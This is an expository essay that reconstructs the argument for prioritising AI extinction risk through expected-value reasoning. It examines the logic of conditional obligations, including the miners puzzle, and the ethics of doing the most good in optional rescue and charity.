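# Should work on AI risk focus on extinction? The logic of a conditional expected-value argument

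## The argument and the ideas it relies on

Artificial intelligence (AI) can do harm in many ways, from biased decisions and misinformation to human extinction, the worst case that researchers discuss. People who work on these dangers disagree about which should come first. Those who would start with extinction often make a conditional argument, called the focus argument: if we are working on preventing bad outcomes from AI, we should focus on the worst possible one, which is extinction. The argument can be stated briefly and without giving a probability, and many objections to it start from these two features.

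### Where the argument comes from

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the reasoning an influential form in his essay "Astronomical Waste". As *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) recounts, he argued that reducing existential risk should be "priority number one, two, three and four" for utilitarians who add up the welfare of everyone who will ever live and who neither seek nor avoid risk for its own sake. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of another permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. Bostrom later extended the claim to anyone who acts out of impersonal concern, and condensed it into a rule of thumb called Maxipok. Both claims are conditional, since they concern people who have a certain aim and do not imply that everyone must have it.

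The idea reached a wide public on 30 May 2023, when the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, published a 22-word statement. It called for preventing extinction from AI to be "a global priority" alongside other dangers to whole societies, such as pandemics and nuclear war. *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn* (Roose, 2023) reports that more than 350 people signed it. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists among them the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

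The statement is weaker than the focus argument. It puts extinction from AI on a level with pandemics and nuclear war, but it doesn't compare extinction with other harms from AI or give a probability. The press release also describes addressing the harms that AI already causes as crucial. The signatories did not propose any remedy. The centre's director, Dan Hendrycks, explained that a long list of interventions would have diluted the message, according to The Verge's *Top AI researchers and CEOs warn against ‘risk of extinction’*. The preamble is closer to the focus argument. As quoted in DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), it acknowledges a "broad spectrum" of urgent risks and then singles out the difficulty of voicing concern about the most severe.

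*Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023), a reply published the next day, conceded that recent progress had perhaps made it more likely that a rogue AI system would wipe out humanity. It argued that the danger was still not a global priority, because other AI risks are as important and much more urgent. It held that people who use AI negligently or maliciously are likely to cause the feared harms well before an autonomous system could. This is a disagreement about likelihood and timing, and the 22-word statement addresses neither.

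### The premises

Neither Bostrom's claim nor the 2023 statement spells out the focus argument step by step. Written as numbered premises, with expected loss standing for the probability of a bad outcome multiplied by how bad it would be, it runs as follows:

1. We are working on preventing bad outcomes from AI.
2. Whoever does so should work where a unit of effort prevents the most expected loss.
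3. Extinction is the worst possible outcome.
4. Extinction is probable enough. (Usually unstated.)
5. Work can reduce its probability. (Usually unstated.)
6. So we should focus on extinction.

In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) also reconstructed three arguments from the opposing side, including the claim that talk of existential risk distracts from present harms. One premise of that argument is that such talk increases hype and investment. They found no evidence for this premise, and thought a simpler explanation was that ChatGPT had caused both the investment and the worry. They also cautioned that a reconstruction is a plausible version of an argument, and that no particular person need endorse all of it. The same caution applies to the six lines above.

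An argument is valid if its conclusion must be true whenever its premises are. It is sound if it is valid and its premises are true. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Validity and Soundness* gives an example of a valid argument with absurd premises: every toaster is made of gold, and everything made of gold is a time-travel device, so every toaster is a time-travel device. The entry adds that a bad argument can still have a true conclusion. A flaw in the focus argument would therefore not show that work on extinction is a mistake, since there might be other good reasons for it.

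The focus argument is invalid with premises (1) to (3) alone, as a household example shows. A family agrees to spend its home-safety money where each pound prevents the most expected loss. The worst thing that could happen to the house is a direct hit from a large meteorite, which would kill everyone inside. All three premises have true counterparts here, but the family should buy smoke alarms, because a meteorite strike is extremely improbable and nothing the family can afford would make one less likely.

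Premises (4) and (5) exclude such cases only if two phrases are read strictly. "Probable enough" must mean at or above the threshold probability, which is the lowest probability at which work against extinction prevents more expected loss than the best alternative work. "Can reduce" must mean "can reduce by a worthwhile amount", which depends on tractability, the share of a problem's expected loss that a given amount of work would remove. On this reading, premises (2), (4) and (5) together imply the conclusion for anyone who satisfies (1).

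Speakers often leave out premises, and often this does no harm. For example, we can infer from "Juan is a bachelor" that Juan is not married. Some logicians would say that this inference contains a hidden premise, that all bachelors are unmarried, but that premise could not be false. The short version of the focus argument leaves out premises (4) and (5), which could be false, and a listener who agrees with it may accept both without having considered either.

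### Expected value and expected loss

Premise (2) comes from decision theory. The expected value of an action is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability:

EV = p₁v₁ + p₂v₂ + … + pₙvₙ

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* considers a walker deciding whether to carry an umbrella when the probability of rain is 0.6. Carrying it has a value of 5 in any weather. Leaving it at home has a value of 0 in rain and 10 in sunshine, so its expected value is 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4. This is less than 5, so the walker should take the umbrella. If the values were instead 4 for carrying it, 2 for getting wet and 8 for walking without it in the sun, leaving it at home would have an expected value of 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 8 = 4.4. This is more than 4, so the walker should leave it at home.

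The walker ranks the outcomes in the same order both times, and only the distances between them change. This matters because premise (3) ranks extinction as the worst outcome without specifying how much worse it is than the others. If extinction were only slightly worse than the next-worst outcome, a difference in probability could easily outweigh that difference in badness. Defenders of the focus argument usually mean that extinction is worse by a very wide margin, and the argument needs that stronger claim.

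Expected loss is the same calculation applied to bad outcomes. An accident that would kill 1,000 people and has a 1% chance of happening carries an expected loss of 10 deaths, the same as an accident that would kill 100 and has a 10% chance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007) traces the use of the word "risk" for this quantity to a 1975 American study of nuclear reactor safety, and describes it as now the standard technical meaning in many disciplines. Ordinary speakers use the word more loosely, for any situation in which something bad might happen. "The risk of extinction from AI" can therefore refer to an expected loss or just to the possibility of extinction, and people could sign the 2023 statement without choosing between these meanings.

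The probabilities in these sums may be credences rather than measured frequencies, which don't exist for an event without precedent. A credence is a person's degree of confidence in a claim, on a scale from 0 to 1. Someone who is 80% confident of rain, to use the figure in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology*, has a credence of 0.8. In 2026 Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, wrote that AI could kill all humans and put the chance of this within the next decade above 10%. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, quotes the remark and doubts that anyone knows what a sensible estimate would look like. Hubinger's claim that AI could kill everyone is only about possibility, but the figure expresses a credence above 0.1, which can go into an expected-loss sum.

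### Extinction and other catastrophes

An expected-value calculation also needs a definite outcome, and writers on AI are often vague about which outcome they mean. Swoboda and colleagues found that both critics and proponents use "catastrophic", "extreme" and "existential" interchangeably.

Greaves (2023) points out in *Concepts of existential catastrophe* that humanity will eventually die out whatever anyone does, if only because of the heat death of the universe, so the concern is premature extinction. Greaves also argues that the end of *Homo sapiens* need not be a disaster from an impartial point of view if beings with the same intelligence and capacity for welfare replace us. The focus argument concerns the simplest case, in which AI causes all humans to die long before they would otherwise have died out.

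Existential catastrophe is a wider category than extinction. Greaves's examples include a nuclear war or pandemic that leaves a small remnant of humanity permanently at subsistence level, and a totalitarian regime that takes permanent control of the world. *Beyond Existential Risk* adds a future in which a hostile AI disempowers humanity but conserves the species, much as people conserve giant pandas. Humanity does not die out early in any of these cases. Bostrom's priority claim was about existential catastrophe, so citing it to support a focus on extinction alone narrows the claim.

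Lesser catastrophes rank below both. They may be vast, but humanity could still recover from them. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, call it a catastrophe when AI systems kill millions of people or more. They apply "existential risk" to extinction, to a drastic fall in population lasting thousands of years, and to a loss of human autonomy, whereas Swoboda and colleagues reserve the term for extinction. Cappelen and colleagues point out that doom is less probable when it is defined more strictly.

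Forecasts support this. The Irish Times' *If AI has a ‘10% chance’ of killing us all by 2030* (2026) reports a study that drew on 89 "superforecasters", people with a better than average record of prediction, and on other experts. The study estimated a 2.1% chance of an AI catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity by the end of the century, and a 0.38% chance of extinction through AI. The first figure is more than five times the second, and only the extinction figure bears directly on premise (4). A commission of the medical journal *The Lancet* also separated severity from likelihood. Common Dreams' *'Malicious Use' of AI, Nuclear War Pose Extinction Threat to Humanity* reports that the commission examined 17 global threats and found "extinction potential" in two, nuclear conflict and the misuse of AI, while the journal's editorial judged both unlikely.

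### A calculation by Timothy Gowers

The mathematician Timothy Gowers gave an example of the expected-value reasoning in October 2026. Jacob Tsimerman, who had just received a Fields Medal, had announced a move from mathematics to AI safety and was setting up an institute for mathematicians who wanted to help. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, Gowers (2026) explains why he joined its advisory panel although he did not know how worried to be. He writes that if mathematicians can reduce the probability of extinction by 0.1%, the expected number of lives saved is over eight million, and "surely that's worth doing".

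About 8.3 billion people are alive, and 0.1% of 8.3 billion is 8.3 million. But "reduce by 0.1%" can mean either a cut of 0.1 percentage points, say from 10% to 9.9%, or a cut of 0.1% of the existing risk, which would take 10% down to 9.99%. The table gives the expected number of lives saved on each reading.

| Risk of extinction before the work | Cut of 0.1 percentage points | Cut of 0.1% of the existing risk |
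|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | not possible | 4,150 |
| 1% | 8.3 million | 83,000 |
| 10% | 8.3 million | 830,000 |
| 100% | 8.3 million | 8.3 million |

Gowers must mean a cut of 0.1 percentage points, because a proportional cut of 0.1% would save eight million lives only if extinction were otherwise certain. A cut of 0.1 percentage points saves the same number of lives whether the starting risk is 1% or 10%. But assuming that mathematicians could achieve it implies that the risk is at least 0.1%, since a smaller risk cannot fall by that much.

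Gowers's conclusion is also more modest than the focus argument's, because an effort can be worth making without being the best one available. Gowers reports that Tsimerman himself expects that an international treaty slowing AI development would do far more for safety than mathematicians could, especially in the short term. The sum also counts only people now alive. Bostrom's utilitarians would add everyone who might live later, which would make the total enormously larger.

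Gowers stated his figure conditionally, and everyone who makes the focus argument also argues conditionally. Are they claiming that extinction has some probability, or only that nobody has ruled it out? And is the argument sound once its unstated premises are added?

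## What the "if" in the argument commits a speaker to

The short form of the focus argument is a conditional recommendation: if you are working to prevent bad outcomes from AI, you should focus on extinction. This does not imply that you should work to prevent those outcomes. Its implications for people who already do are less obvious, because "if" and "should" can combine in more than one way. Specialists in deontic logic, the logic of obligation and permission, have argued about these combinations for more than sixty years.

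### Three readings

Let O(B) stand for "you ought to do B", and let an arrow stand for "if … then". On the narrow-scope reading, the recommendation has the form A → O(B), meaning that if you are doing A, then you ought to do B. The "ought" applies only to B. On the wide-scope reading, it has the form O(A → B), meaning that you ought to make it the case that if you do A, you do B. The "ought" applies to the whole conditional, so you violate the recommendation only by doing A without B.

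The conditional-obligation reading uses a single two-place operator, O(B | A), which means that B is best given A. In an early version described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic*, O(B | A) is true when, among the situations in which you do A, you do B in all the best ones.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Structural Rationality* illustrates the difference in scope with Ava, an environmental activist who believes she ought to extinguish all human life. Many philosophers think rationality requires people to intend what they believe they ought to do. If this requirement has narrow scope, Ava can comply only by forming the intention, but if it has wide scope, she can also comply by giving up the belief.

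The three readings also differ on factual detachment, the step from "if A, you should do B" and "A" to "you should do B". In deontic detachment, the second premise is "you ought to do A" instead of "you are doing A".

| Reading | Does "you are doing A" yield "you ought to do B"? | Does "you ought to do A" yield "you ought to do B"? |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow scope, A → O(B) | Yes | No |
| Wide scope, O(A → B) | No | Yes |
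| Conditional obligation, O(B \| A) | Only if A is settled, on many accounts | Yes |

In 1963 Roderick Chisholm published a puzzle showing that nobody can accept both kinds of detachment without restriction. It consists of four statements that seem consistent. Jones ought to go and help his neighbours. It ought to be that if he goes, he tells them he is coming. If he doesn't go, he ought not to tell them he is coming. He doesn't go. But deontic detachment from the first two implies that Jones ought to tell the neighbours he is coming, and factual detachment from the last two implies that he ought not to. Theorists have usually given up one kind or the other. According to Willer's *Dynamic Thoughts on Ifs and Oughts*, the prominent theories of Lewis and Kratzer reject factual detachment, while Arregui's rejects deontic detachment.

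Factual detachment looks worst when A is both wrong and avoidable. It may be true that if Doe kills his mother, he ought to kill her gently. But we should not infer from the fact that he is going to kill her that he ought to kill her gently, because he ought not to kill her at all.

Factual detachment can fail in the same way for anyone who ought to be doing something else, even if they are doing something unlike murder, such as working on AI risk. Suppose a doctor on night duty is neglecting the ward to write about the dangers of AI. It may be true that if she is writing about them, extinction is the best subject, but she ought to go back to her patients.

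Defenders of the conditional-obligation reading therefore often allow factual detachment only when A is settled, meaning that the person can no longer change it. The doctor can stop writing, so A is not settled for her. But suppose a foundation's charter restricts its spending to AI risk. Its trustees cannot fund malaria nets instead, so if the focus argument's conditional is true, they can conclude that they should focus on extinction.

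In elementary logic, a conditional is true whenever its first part is false. If the narrow-scope reading uses this kind of conditional, it has a separate problem, because people who do no work on AI risk could truly say "if I am working on AI risk, I ought to focus on chess". Defenders of narrow scope avoid this by using a stronger kind of conditional.

### Goals and means

Immanuel Kant called recommendations that depend on a person's aims hypothetical imperatives. The philosopher Philippa Foot's *In Defence of the Hypothetical Imperative* explains that they apply only if a person has certain desires or interests, whereas Kant's categorical imperatives apply to people whatever they want. Kant compared the rules a physician follows to cure a patient with those a poisoner follows to kill one. Both sets can be correct about the means, whatever we think of the ends.

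*A Problem for the Unity of Normativity* shows what goes wrong if we detach the "ought" from such a recommendation. If you want to poison your wealthy aunt, you ought to use cyanide. You do want to poison her. By modus ponens, which lets us infer Q from "if P, then Q" and P, you ought to give her cyanide, which is plainly false. John Broome's solution implies only a wide-scope "ought", which applies to the whole conditional, so you can satisfy it by ceasing to want to poison her. Preventing harm from AI is a good aim, but here too, merely having the aim does not create a duty to pursue it by the best means.

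*Anankastic Conditionals and Related Matters* (von Fintel and Iatridou, 2006) discusses a related class of sentences, such as "If you want to go to Harlem, you have to take the A train". It also discusses a pair of examples from the philosopher R. M. Hare, "If you want sugar in your soup, you should ask the waiter" and "If you want sugar in your soup, you should see a doctor". Asking the waiter is a way to get sugar, whereas the advice to see a doctor treats the desire as a symptom. The two "if" clauses are identical, so listeners have to work out from the rest of the sentence whether the clause specifies a goal.

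How such sentences get their meaning is still disputed. *A pragmatic solution to anankastic conditionals* (2025) points out that standard accounts fail to derive that meaning, because "have to" in the Harlem sentence seems to depend on your going to Harlem rather than on your wanting to go.

In the focus argument, the "if" clause mentions an activity, and listeners have to supply the goal, which varies among the people who do the work. Someone who audits hiring software for racial bias is working to prevent bad outcomes from AI in the ordinary sense of the words, but her goal is fair hiring, and research on extinction does not help achieve that. It may help achieve a broader goal, such as preventing as much expected loss from AI as possible. Premise (2) assumes that everyone who does the work either has this broader goal or ought to act as if they did. This assumption is disputed in the ethics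 of optional aid, and the logic of "if" does not settle the dispute.

Even for people with the broader goal, the recommendation is weaker than the Harlem sentence. Taking the A train is supposed to be necessary for reaching Harlem, but focusing on extinction is not necessary for preventing harm from AI, since people can prevent much of it in other ways. Defenders of the focus argument have to show that focusing on extinction is the best way, which requires comparing expected losses.

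### People who have not started, and people who stop

The focus argument gives nobody a reason to begin working on AI risk. An engineer with no interest in the subject can accept the argument and change nothing. On the narrow-scope reading, the obligation applies only to people who work on AI risk, and the engineer does not. On the wide-scope reading, the engineer already complies by not working on it. The conditional-obligation reading compares only situations in which the engineer works on AI risk, and the engineer's actual situation is not one of them.

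For this reason the argument cannot support the 2023 statement, whose signatories wanted extinction risk to be a priority for the whole world. The facts behind the argument might support the statement. If extinction is likely and preventable, governments and individuals have a reason to start working against it, but a speaker can then give that reason directly, without the "if" clause. Gowers's calculation, for example, has the condition that mathematicians can reduce the probability of extinction. This condition concerns the effects of the work, and anyone who believes it has a reason to start.

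People who already work on AI risk can escape the recommendation by stopping, and on the wide-scope reading, stopping counts as complying with it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Problems for Wide-Scoping* records the objection that giving up an end seems more like escaping from a requirement than complying with it.

The wide-scope reading also has a consequence that few defenders of the focus argument would accept. "If you do A, you do B" is equivalent to "if you don't do B, you don't do A". So "you ought to make it the case that if you work on AI risk, you focus on extinction" is equivalent to "you ought to make it the case that if you don't focus on extinction, you don't work on AI risk". The bias auditor who will not change subjects could meet this requirement by resigning, even though that would prevent no harm and might allow some.

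Conditional obligation does not have this consequence. *Deontic modality based on preference* (2014) gives an example from American politics. Progressives think that if life expectancy rises, the revenues of Social Security, the public pension system, ought to rise too, but not that if revenues stay flat, life expectancy ought not to rise. Similarly, extinction work might be the best kind of work on AI risk, with bias auditing next best and doing nothing worse than either. The auditor would then focus on extinction in the best situations where she works on AI risk, but keep auditing in the best situations where she does not focus on extinction. Most people who make the focus argument probably have this in mind.

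*Problems for Wide-Scoping* considers someone who intends to stay in power, believes that this requires intending to kill a rival, and can give up neither the intention nor the belief. This person can satisfy the wide-scope requirement only by intending the killing. If we ought to take the necessary means to whatever we ought to do, then this person ought to intend to kill the rival, which is implausible. The philosopher Michael Bratman replies that people who cannot revise their ends have no reason to make their intentions coherent. Others reject the principle about necessary means.

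### The miners

So far the "if" clause has concerned something a person knows, namely what work they are doing. A different problem arises when it concerns a fact that nobody knows. The standard example comes from Derek Parfit and appears in *Ifs and Oughts* (Kolodny and MacFarlane, 2010). Ten miners are either all in shaft A or all in shaft B, and we do not know which. Floodwater is coming, and we have enough sandbags to block one shaft. If we block one, all the water goes into the other and kills anyone inside. If we block neither, both shafts fill halfway, and only the miner lowest down drowns. The last column below assumes that the miners are equally likely to be in either shaft.

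| Action | Saved if the miners are in A | Saved if the miners are in B | Expected number saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block shaft A | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| Block shaft B | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| Block neither | 9 | 9 | 9 |

We should clearly block neither shaft. But it also seems true that if the miners are in shaft A, we ought to block shaft A, and if they are in shaft B, we ought to block shaft B. Since they are in one or the other, it seems to follow that we ought to block one of the shafts, which contradicts the obvious answer.

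One response is that what we ought to do depends on all the facts, known and unknown, so we ought to block whichever shaft the miners are in. Kolodny and MacFarlane object that this "ought" is useless to people deciding what to do. We should block neither shaft, even though we know another choice would be better given all the facts.

Another response is that what we ought to do depends only on what we know, so at least one of the two conditionals is false. But suppose an adviser who knows where the miners are tells us, "No, you ought to block shaft A." The adviser seems to be disagreeing with us, not just making a claim about our evidence. Distinguishing an objective sense of "ought" from a subjective one doesn't help much, because we and the adviser would then be using the word in different senses and wouldn't actually disagree.

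Giving "ought" wide scope makes the original argument invalid, but a slightly longer one remains valid. If we ought to make both conditionals true, then in all the best situations we block the shaft that the miners are in. The miners must be in one of the two shafts, so in all the best situations we block one shaft. It follows that we ought to block one shaft, which is wrong. The conditional-obligation reading avoids this result, but Kolodny and MacFarlane doubt that "if … ought" is a special idiom, because every known language would have to have it.

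They solve this by giving up modus ponens for such sentences. They treat an "if" clause as a temporary addition to our information. To evaluate "if the miners are in shaft A, we ought to block shaft A", we set aside the possibility that the miners are in shaft B and ask what would be best given that they are in shaft A. Blocking shaft A would be best, so the conditional is true. But our actual information leaves both possibilities open, so even if the miners are in fact in shaft A, it isn't true, relative to what we know, that we ought to block it.

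On this account, factual detachment is safe when we know that the "if" clause is true, because adding it to our information changes nothing. It can fail when we merely suppose that the clause is true. Even then, it is safe if the conclusion does not depend on our information. For example, if the miners have a jackhammer if they are in shaft A and a blowtorch if they are in shaft B, then they have one of the two tools whichever shaft they are in.

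Philosophers disagree about this diagnosis. Charlow (2013), in *What we know and what to do*, argues that giving up modus ponens is beside the point. Dowell, in *Contextualist Solutions to Three Puzzles about Practical Conditionals*, defends a theory on which the meaning of "ought" varies with context. Caso (2026), in *A Partition-Based Semantics for Deontic Modals*, revisits Kolodny and MacFarlane's two main claims, that "ought" is relative to information and that modus ponens fails for it. Philosophers disagree much less about what to do. *From Actions to Obligations* (2026) formally models the case of an agent with no information about where the miners are, and in that model blocking neither shaft has the highest expected value.

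The answer does depend on probabilities. If the probability that the miners are in shaft A is p, blocking that shaft saves 10p miners on average. This is more than the 9 saved by blocking neither shaft only if p is greater than 0.9. The two conditionals are the same whether p is 0.5 or 0.95, but we should block neither shaft if p is 0.5 and block shaft A if it is 0.95.

### If AI will cause extinction, and if it will not

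Some people similarly reason that if AI will cause extinction, we should work on extinction, and if it will not, we should work on other harms. In the first conditional, the speaker presumably means that AI will cause extinction unless someone prevents it, since work on extinction would be pointless if AI were going to cause it whatever we did.

With that repair, both conditionals may be true, and one of the two "if" clauses must be true. But we don't know which, so we can't infer either recommendation. Neither conditional implies anything about what to do while we are uncertain, so it would be a mistake to conclude that we should put all our effort into the likelier case.

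A third option might be better than both. Suppose that stricter testing of AI systems before release would do nine-tenths as much good as specialised work in either case. If the same amount of good were at stake in both, the choice would have the same structure as the miners case, and testing would be best unless we were more than 90% sure of one answer. In reality the amounts are very unequal. If preventing extinction would do a thousand times as much good as preventing the other harms, specialised work on extinction could be best even at a low probability. So we need to know the probability, how bad each outcome would be and how much the work would achieve, and the two conditionals contain none of this information.

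A low probability alone does not settle the matter either. Kolodny and MacFarlane point out that a driver should not speed through a blind intersection on a country road, even though very probably no car is coming. Defenders of the focus argument can use this example against anyone who dismisses extinction merely because it is unlikely, but it does not justify ignoring how unlikely extinction is.

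A pair of conditionals can sometimes settle what we ought to do. *From Conditional Oughts to Qualitative Decision Theory* (2013) states the principle that if you ought to do something given C, and ought to do the same thing given not-C, you ought to do it even if you don't know whether C is true. A measure that is the best choice whether or not AI threatens extinction meets this condition. But the principle applies only if the specific action is the same in both cases. We ought to block one shaft if the miners are in A, and we ought to block one shaft if they are in B, yet we ought not to block one shaft, because "block one shaft" describes a different action in each case. "Specialise" also describes a different action in each case. It might be best to specialise in extinction if it is coming and in other harms if it is not, but to divide our effort while we don't know.

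The focus argument avoids this difficulty because its "if" clause is about what we are doing. People who work on AI risk know that they do, so on Kolodny and MacFarlane's account they can infer the recommendation from the conditional, at least as long as they are going to continue.

The "if" clause, "we are working on preventing bad outcomes from AI," also contains no claim about extinction, since it could be true even if the probability of extinction were zero. Similarly, someone who says "if we are working on preventing damage to the house, we should focus on the worst possible damage" does not imply that a meteorite will hit it. Someone making the short form of the focus argument therefore asserts no probability of extinction. The phrase "worst possible" suggests at most that extinction is possible, which is a much weaker claim.

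Whether the recommendation is correct depends on premises (4) and (5). A speaker must rely on a probability to defend the sentence, even if they don't give one when they say it.

### Conditional probabilities

Many claims about AI and extinction contain an "if" of another kind. "If someone builds superhuman AI, there is a 30% chance that humanity dies out" expresses a conditional probability. Write E for extinction caused by AI and S for the creation of superhuman AI. The probability of E given S is then

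P(E | S) = P(E and S) / P(S).

Logicians deliberately modelled the notation for conditional obligation, O(B | A), on that of conditional probability, so the two look alike. But O(B | A) is a recommendation, whereas P(E | S) is only a number between 0 and 1.

| Statement | What the "if" clause is about | What the statement provides |
|---|---|---|
| If we are working on AI risk, we should focus on extinction. | Our own activity | A recommendation |
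| If AI will cause extinction unless someone prevents it, we should work on extinction. | An unknown fact | A recommendation for people who know that fact |
| If someone builds superhuman AI, extinction has a probability of 0.3. | A possible future event | A probability |

A conditional probability also differs from the overall probability of extinction, so dropping the "if" can exaggerate the danger. Suppose P(E | S) is 0.3, P(S) is 0.2, and only superhuman AI could cause extinction. The probability that AI causes extinction is then 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06. It would equal 0.3 only if superhuman AI were certain to arrive. Estimates that multiply several such steps give more chances to make this mistake.

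A high conditional probability does not commit anyone to the focus argument. Someone who puts P(E | S) at 0.9 might conclude that nobody should build superhuman AI, that safety research is urgent, or, if nothing would help, that effort should go elsewhere. Someone who puts it at only 0.001 could still accept the focus argument if they thought that extinction would be bad enough and that work could reduce the risk enough.

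## Whether those who choose to help must help where it does most good

According to premise (2), people who work on preventing bad outcomes from AI should work where a unit of effort prevents the most expected loss. Most of them could permissibly have done something else, so the premise would give them a duty about how to help even though they had no duty to help. Philosophers have examined such duties most closely in the ethics of charity, where they ask whether people who may keep their money must give it where it does the most good if they give it away.

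On a commonly cited estimate, $40,000 can train one guide dog in the United States or pay for surgery that reverses the effects of trachoma, an eye disease, for two thousand people in Africa. In *Whether and Where to Give* (2016), the philosopher Theron Pummer describes a common assumption that if it is up to you whether to donate a sum, it is also up to you where it goes. Pummer had raised this with at least three hundred people and estimated that about half found it plausible.

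### Two trains and one arm

Pummer argues against the assumption with an imaginary rescue. One runaway train is heading for a stranger stuck on track A, and another is heading for a hundred strangers stuck on track B. You have time to reach only one of the tracks, where you can stop the train by putting your arm in its way, but you will lose the arm. That sacrifice is large enough that you may do nothing. But if you do give up your arm, it seems wrong to save the one stranger instead of the hundred, even though you were free to save no one.

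Pummer derives from this case the general principle that it is wrong to do something much worse than an available alternative if the alternative involves no greater loss to you, whether in well-being, projects, personal concerns or relationships, and all other things are equal. The principle can also be stated in terms of expected good, so it can apply to work whose success is uncertain, as nearly all work on AI risk is.

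An objector may ask how it can be wrong to give up an arm to save one person when it is permissible to keep the arm and let 101 people die. Pummer replies that saving the one would be permissible if the only alternative were to do nothing. It is wrong when the hundred could be saved instead, because the rescuer refuses to do far more good without sacrificing anything more, whereas someone who saves nobody can at least cite the loss of an arm as a reason.

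The sacrifices required need not be exactly equal. If saving the hundred would also give you a mild sore throat, it would still seem wrong to save the one. Pummer states stronger principles for cases in which the better act requires moderately more or much more sacrifice, and finds them less plausible as the extra sacrifice grows. People who are very badly off, or who have already sacrificed a great deal for others, may be exempt from even small extra sacrifices.

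### The All or Nothing Problem

Joe Horton published a similar case in 2017, which McMahan (2018), in *Doing Good and Doing the Best*, quotes. A building is about to collapse on two children. You can do nothing, save one child by allowing the building to crush your arms, or save both by allowing it to crush your arms. Horton's All or Nothing Problem is that two plausible claims about this case seem to imply an implausible one:

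- (a) You may save neither child, because of the sacrifice.
- (b) It is wrong to save only one, because saving both requires no greater sacrifice.
- (c) So if you are not going to save both, you ought to save neither rather than only one.

If you dislike one of the children and are willing to save only the other, (c) implies that you ought to let both die. Yet (c) seems to follow from (a) and (b), given the apparently obvious principle that when one act is permissible and another is wrong, we ought to do the permissible one. A parallel argument about AI would imply that people who refuse to work on extinction ought to do no work on AI risk at all. This is much like the result that made the wide-scope reading of the focus argument unattractive.

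Horton rejects (a) for anyone willing to make the sacrifice. If you are willing to lose your arms to save one child, you can't use the loss of your arms to justify letting the other die. You therefore ought to save both, and if you won't, you ought to do the next best thing and save one. Horton accepts (c) for people unwilling to save either child, because applying it to them doesn't discourage anyone who would have saved one.

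In *All or Nothing, but If Not All, Next Best or Nothing*, Pummer (2019) raises two difficulties for Horton's view. First, it implies that nobody ever performs a supererogatory act of sacrifice for others, meaning one that is good but goes beyond duty. Anyone who makes a sacrifice was willing to make it, and on Horton's view that willingness makes the sacrifice a duty. Second, the view treats similar people differently. Suppose two people each face Horton's choice and keep their arms, but one had been willing to give them up and the other never was. Horton's view implies that only the first acted wrongly, though people presumably do not have weaker duties because they are less generous.

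Pummer's own solution keeps (a) and (b) but rejects the principle that leads from them to (c). In Pummer's test case, you can do nothing, press a button that saves a hundred children, or press a second button that saves the same hundred and also prevents another child from losing a foot. Either button will drop you into a pit of red-hot coals, where you will die in agony. You may surely do nothing. Pressing the first button seems wrong, since the second would also save the foot for the same sacrifice. The principle then implies that if you won't press the second button, you ought to let all hundred children die. This is absurd, so Pummer concludes that the principle is false.

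Pummer instead proposes conditional permissions. Saving only the hundred is wrong, but it is permissible if you are not going to save the foot too. In Horton's case, you ought to save both children or neither, but if you are not going to save both, you may save one or neither.

This solution needs a change to the conditional-obligation reading, on which you normally ought to do one of the best acts you have not ruled out. Pummer also allows any remaining act that was permissible from the start. If you set aside saving both children, saving one is the best remaining act and saving neither was always permissible, so you may do either. The wide-scope reading cannot express this view, because on that reading "if you don't save both, you ought to save neither" just means that you ought to save both or neither, which Pummer accepts.

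McMahan imagines a racist who would make a great sacrifice to save a white person, but not if the same sacrifice would also save a black person. McMahan cannot believe that morality forbids the racist from saving only the white person, since she would then die because of the racist's attitudes. McMahan suggests that saving only her is wrong but not impermissible, but is not confident that this is coherent. Conditional permissions give the same practical answer without a new category of acts that are wrong but not impermissible.

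A later paper, *Something Is Okay!*, rejects (b) instead. It argues that people may help others without helping as much as they can, just as someone who makes great sacrifices to improve their health need not make it as good as possible. If this is right, rescue cases do not support premise (2). But it is hard to accept that someone who gives up both arms to save one child may leave the other to die when saving both would require no further sacrifice.

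### From rescue to charity

McMahan accepts that some rescuers have a duty to do the most good they can, but doubts that donors do. The argument starts from a case by Shelly Kagan. You run into a burning building and find a child and a caged bird. You need one hand free to clear a path out, so you can carry only one of them, and you take the bird. McMahan argues that this is wrong because you have already taken the risk that would have excused you from going in, so saving the child now adds little or no burden. Donors differ because they choose a charity before they part with the money.

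To show the difference, McMahan moves the child and the bird to opposite ends of the building, near different entrances, and the rescuer has time to use only one. A bird lover who runs in for the bird never has a chance to save the child without taking a further risk. People choosing a research field are usually in this position too, because they choose before they spend years on the work.

But the two trains case has the same structure, since you choose a track before you lose your arm, and it still seems wrong to save the one stranger. McMahan also finds it counterintuitive that the bird lover may use the bird's entrance, and admits that the argument has other unwelcome implications. If there are two optional ways to rescue someone from an attacker, equally costly and equally effective, and only one harms the attacker, McMahan's reasoning suggests that choosing the harmful one would be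 permissible. The order of choice and sacrifice therefore seems too weak a reason to exempt donors.

Donors' attachments are a better reason for giving where it does less good. The American businesswoman Leona Helmsley left most of an estate worth between $3 billion and $8 billion to a charitable trust whose first purpose was the care of dogs. McMahan points out that giving the money to help people would have been a greater sacrifice for Helmsley than giving it to dogs, because it would have meant abandoning something she cared about. Pummer replies that, as in the sore throat case, a slightly greater sacrifice does not excuse doing far less good. This reply does not settle how much a strong attachment can excuse.

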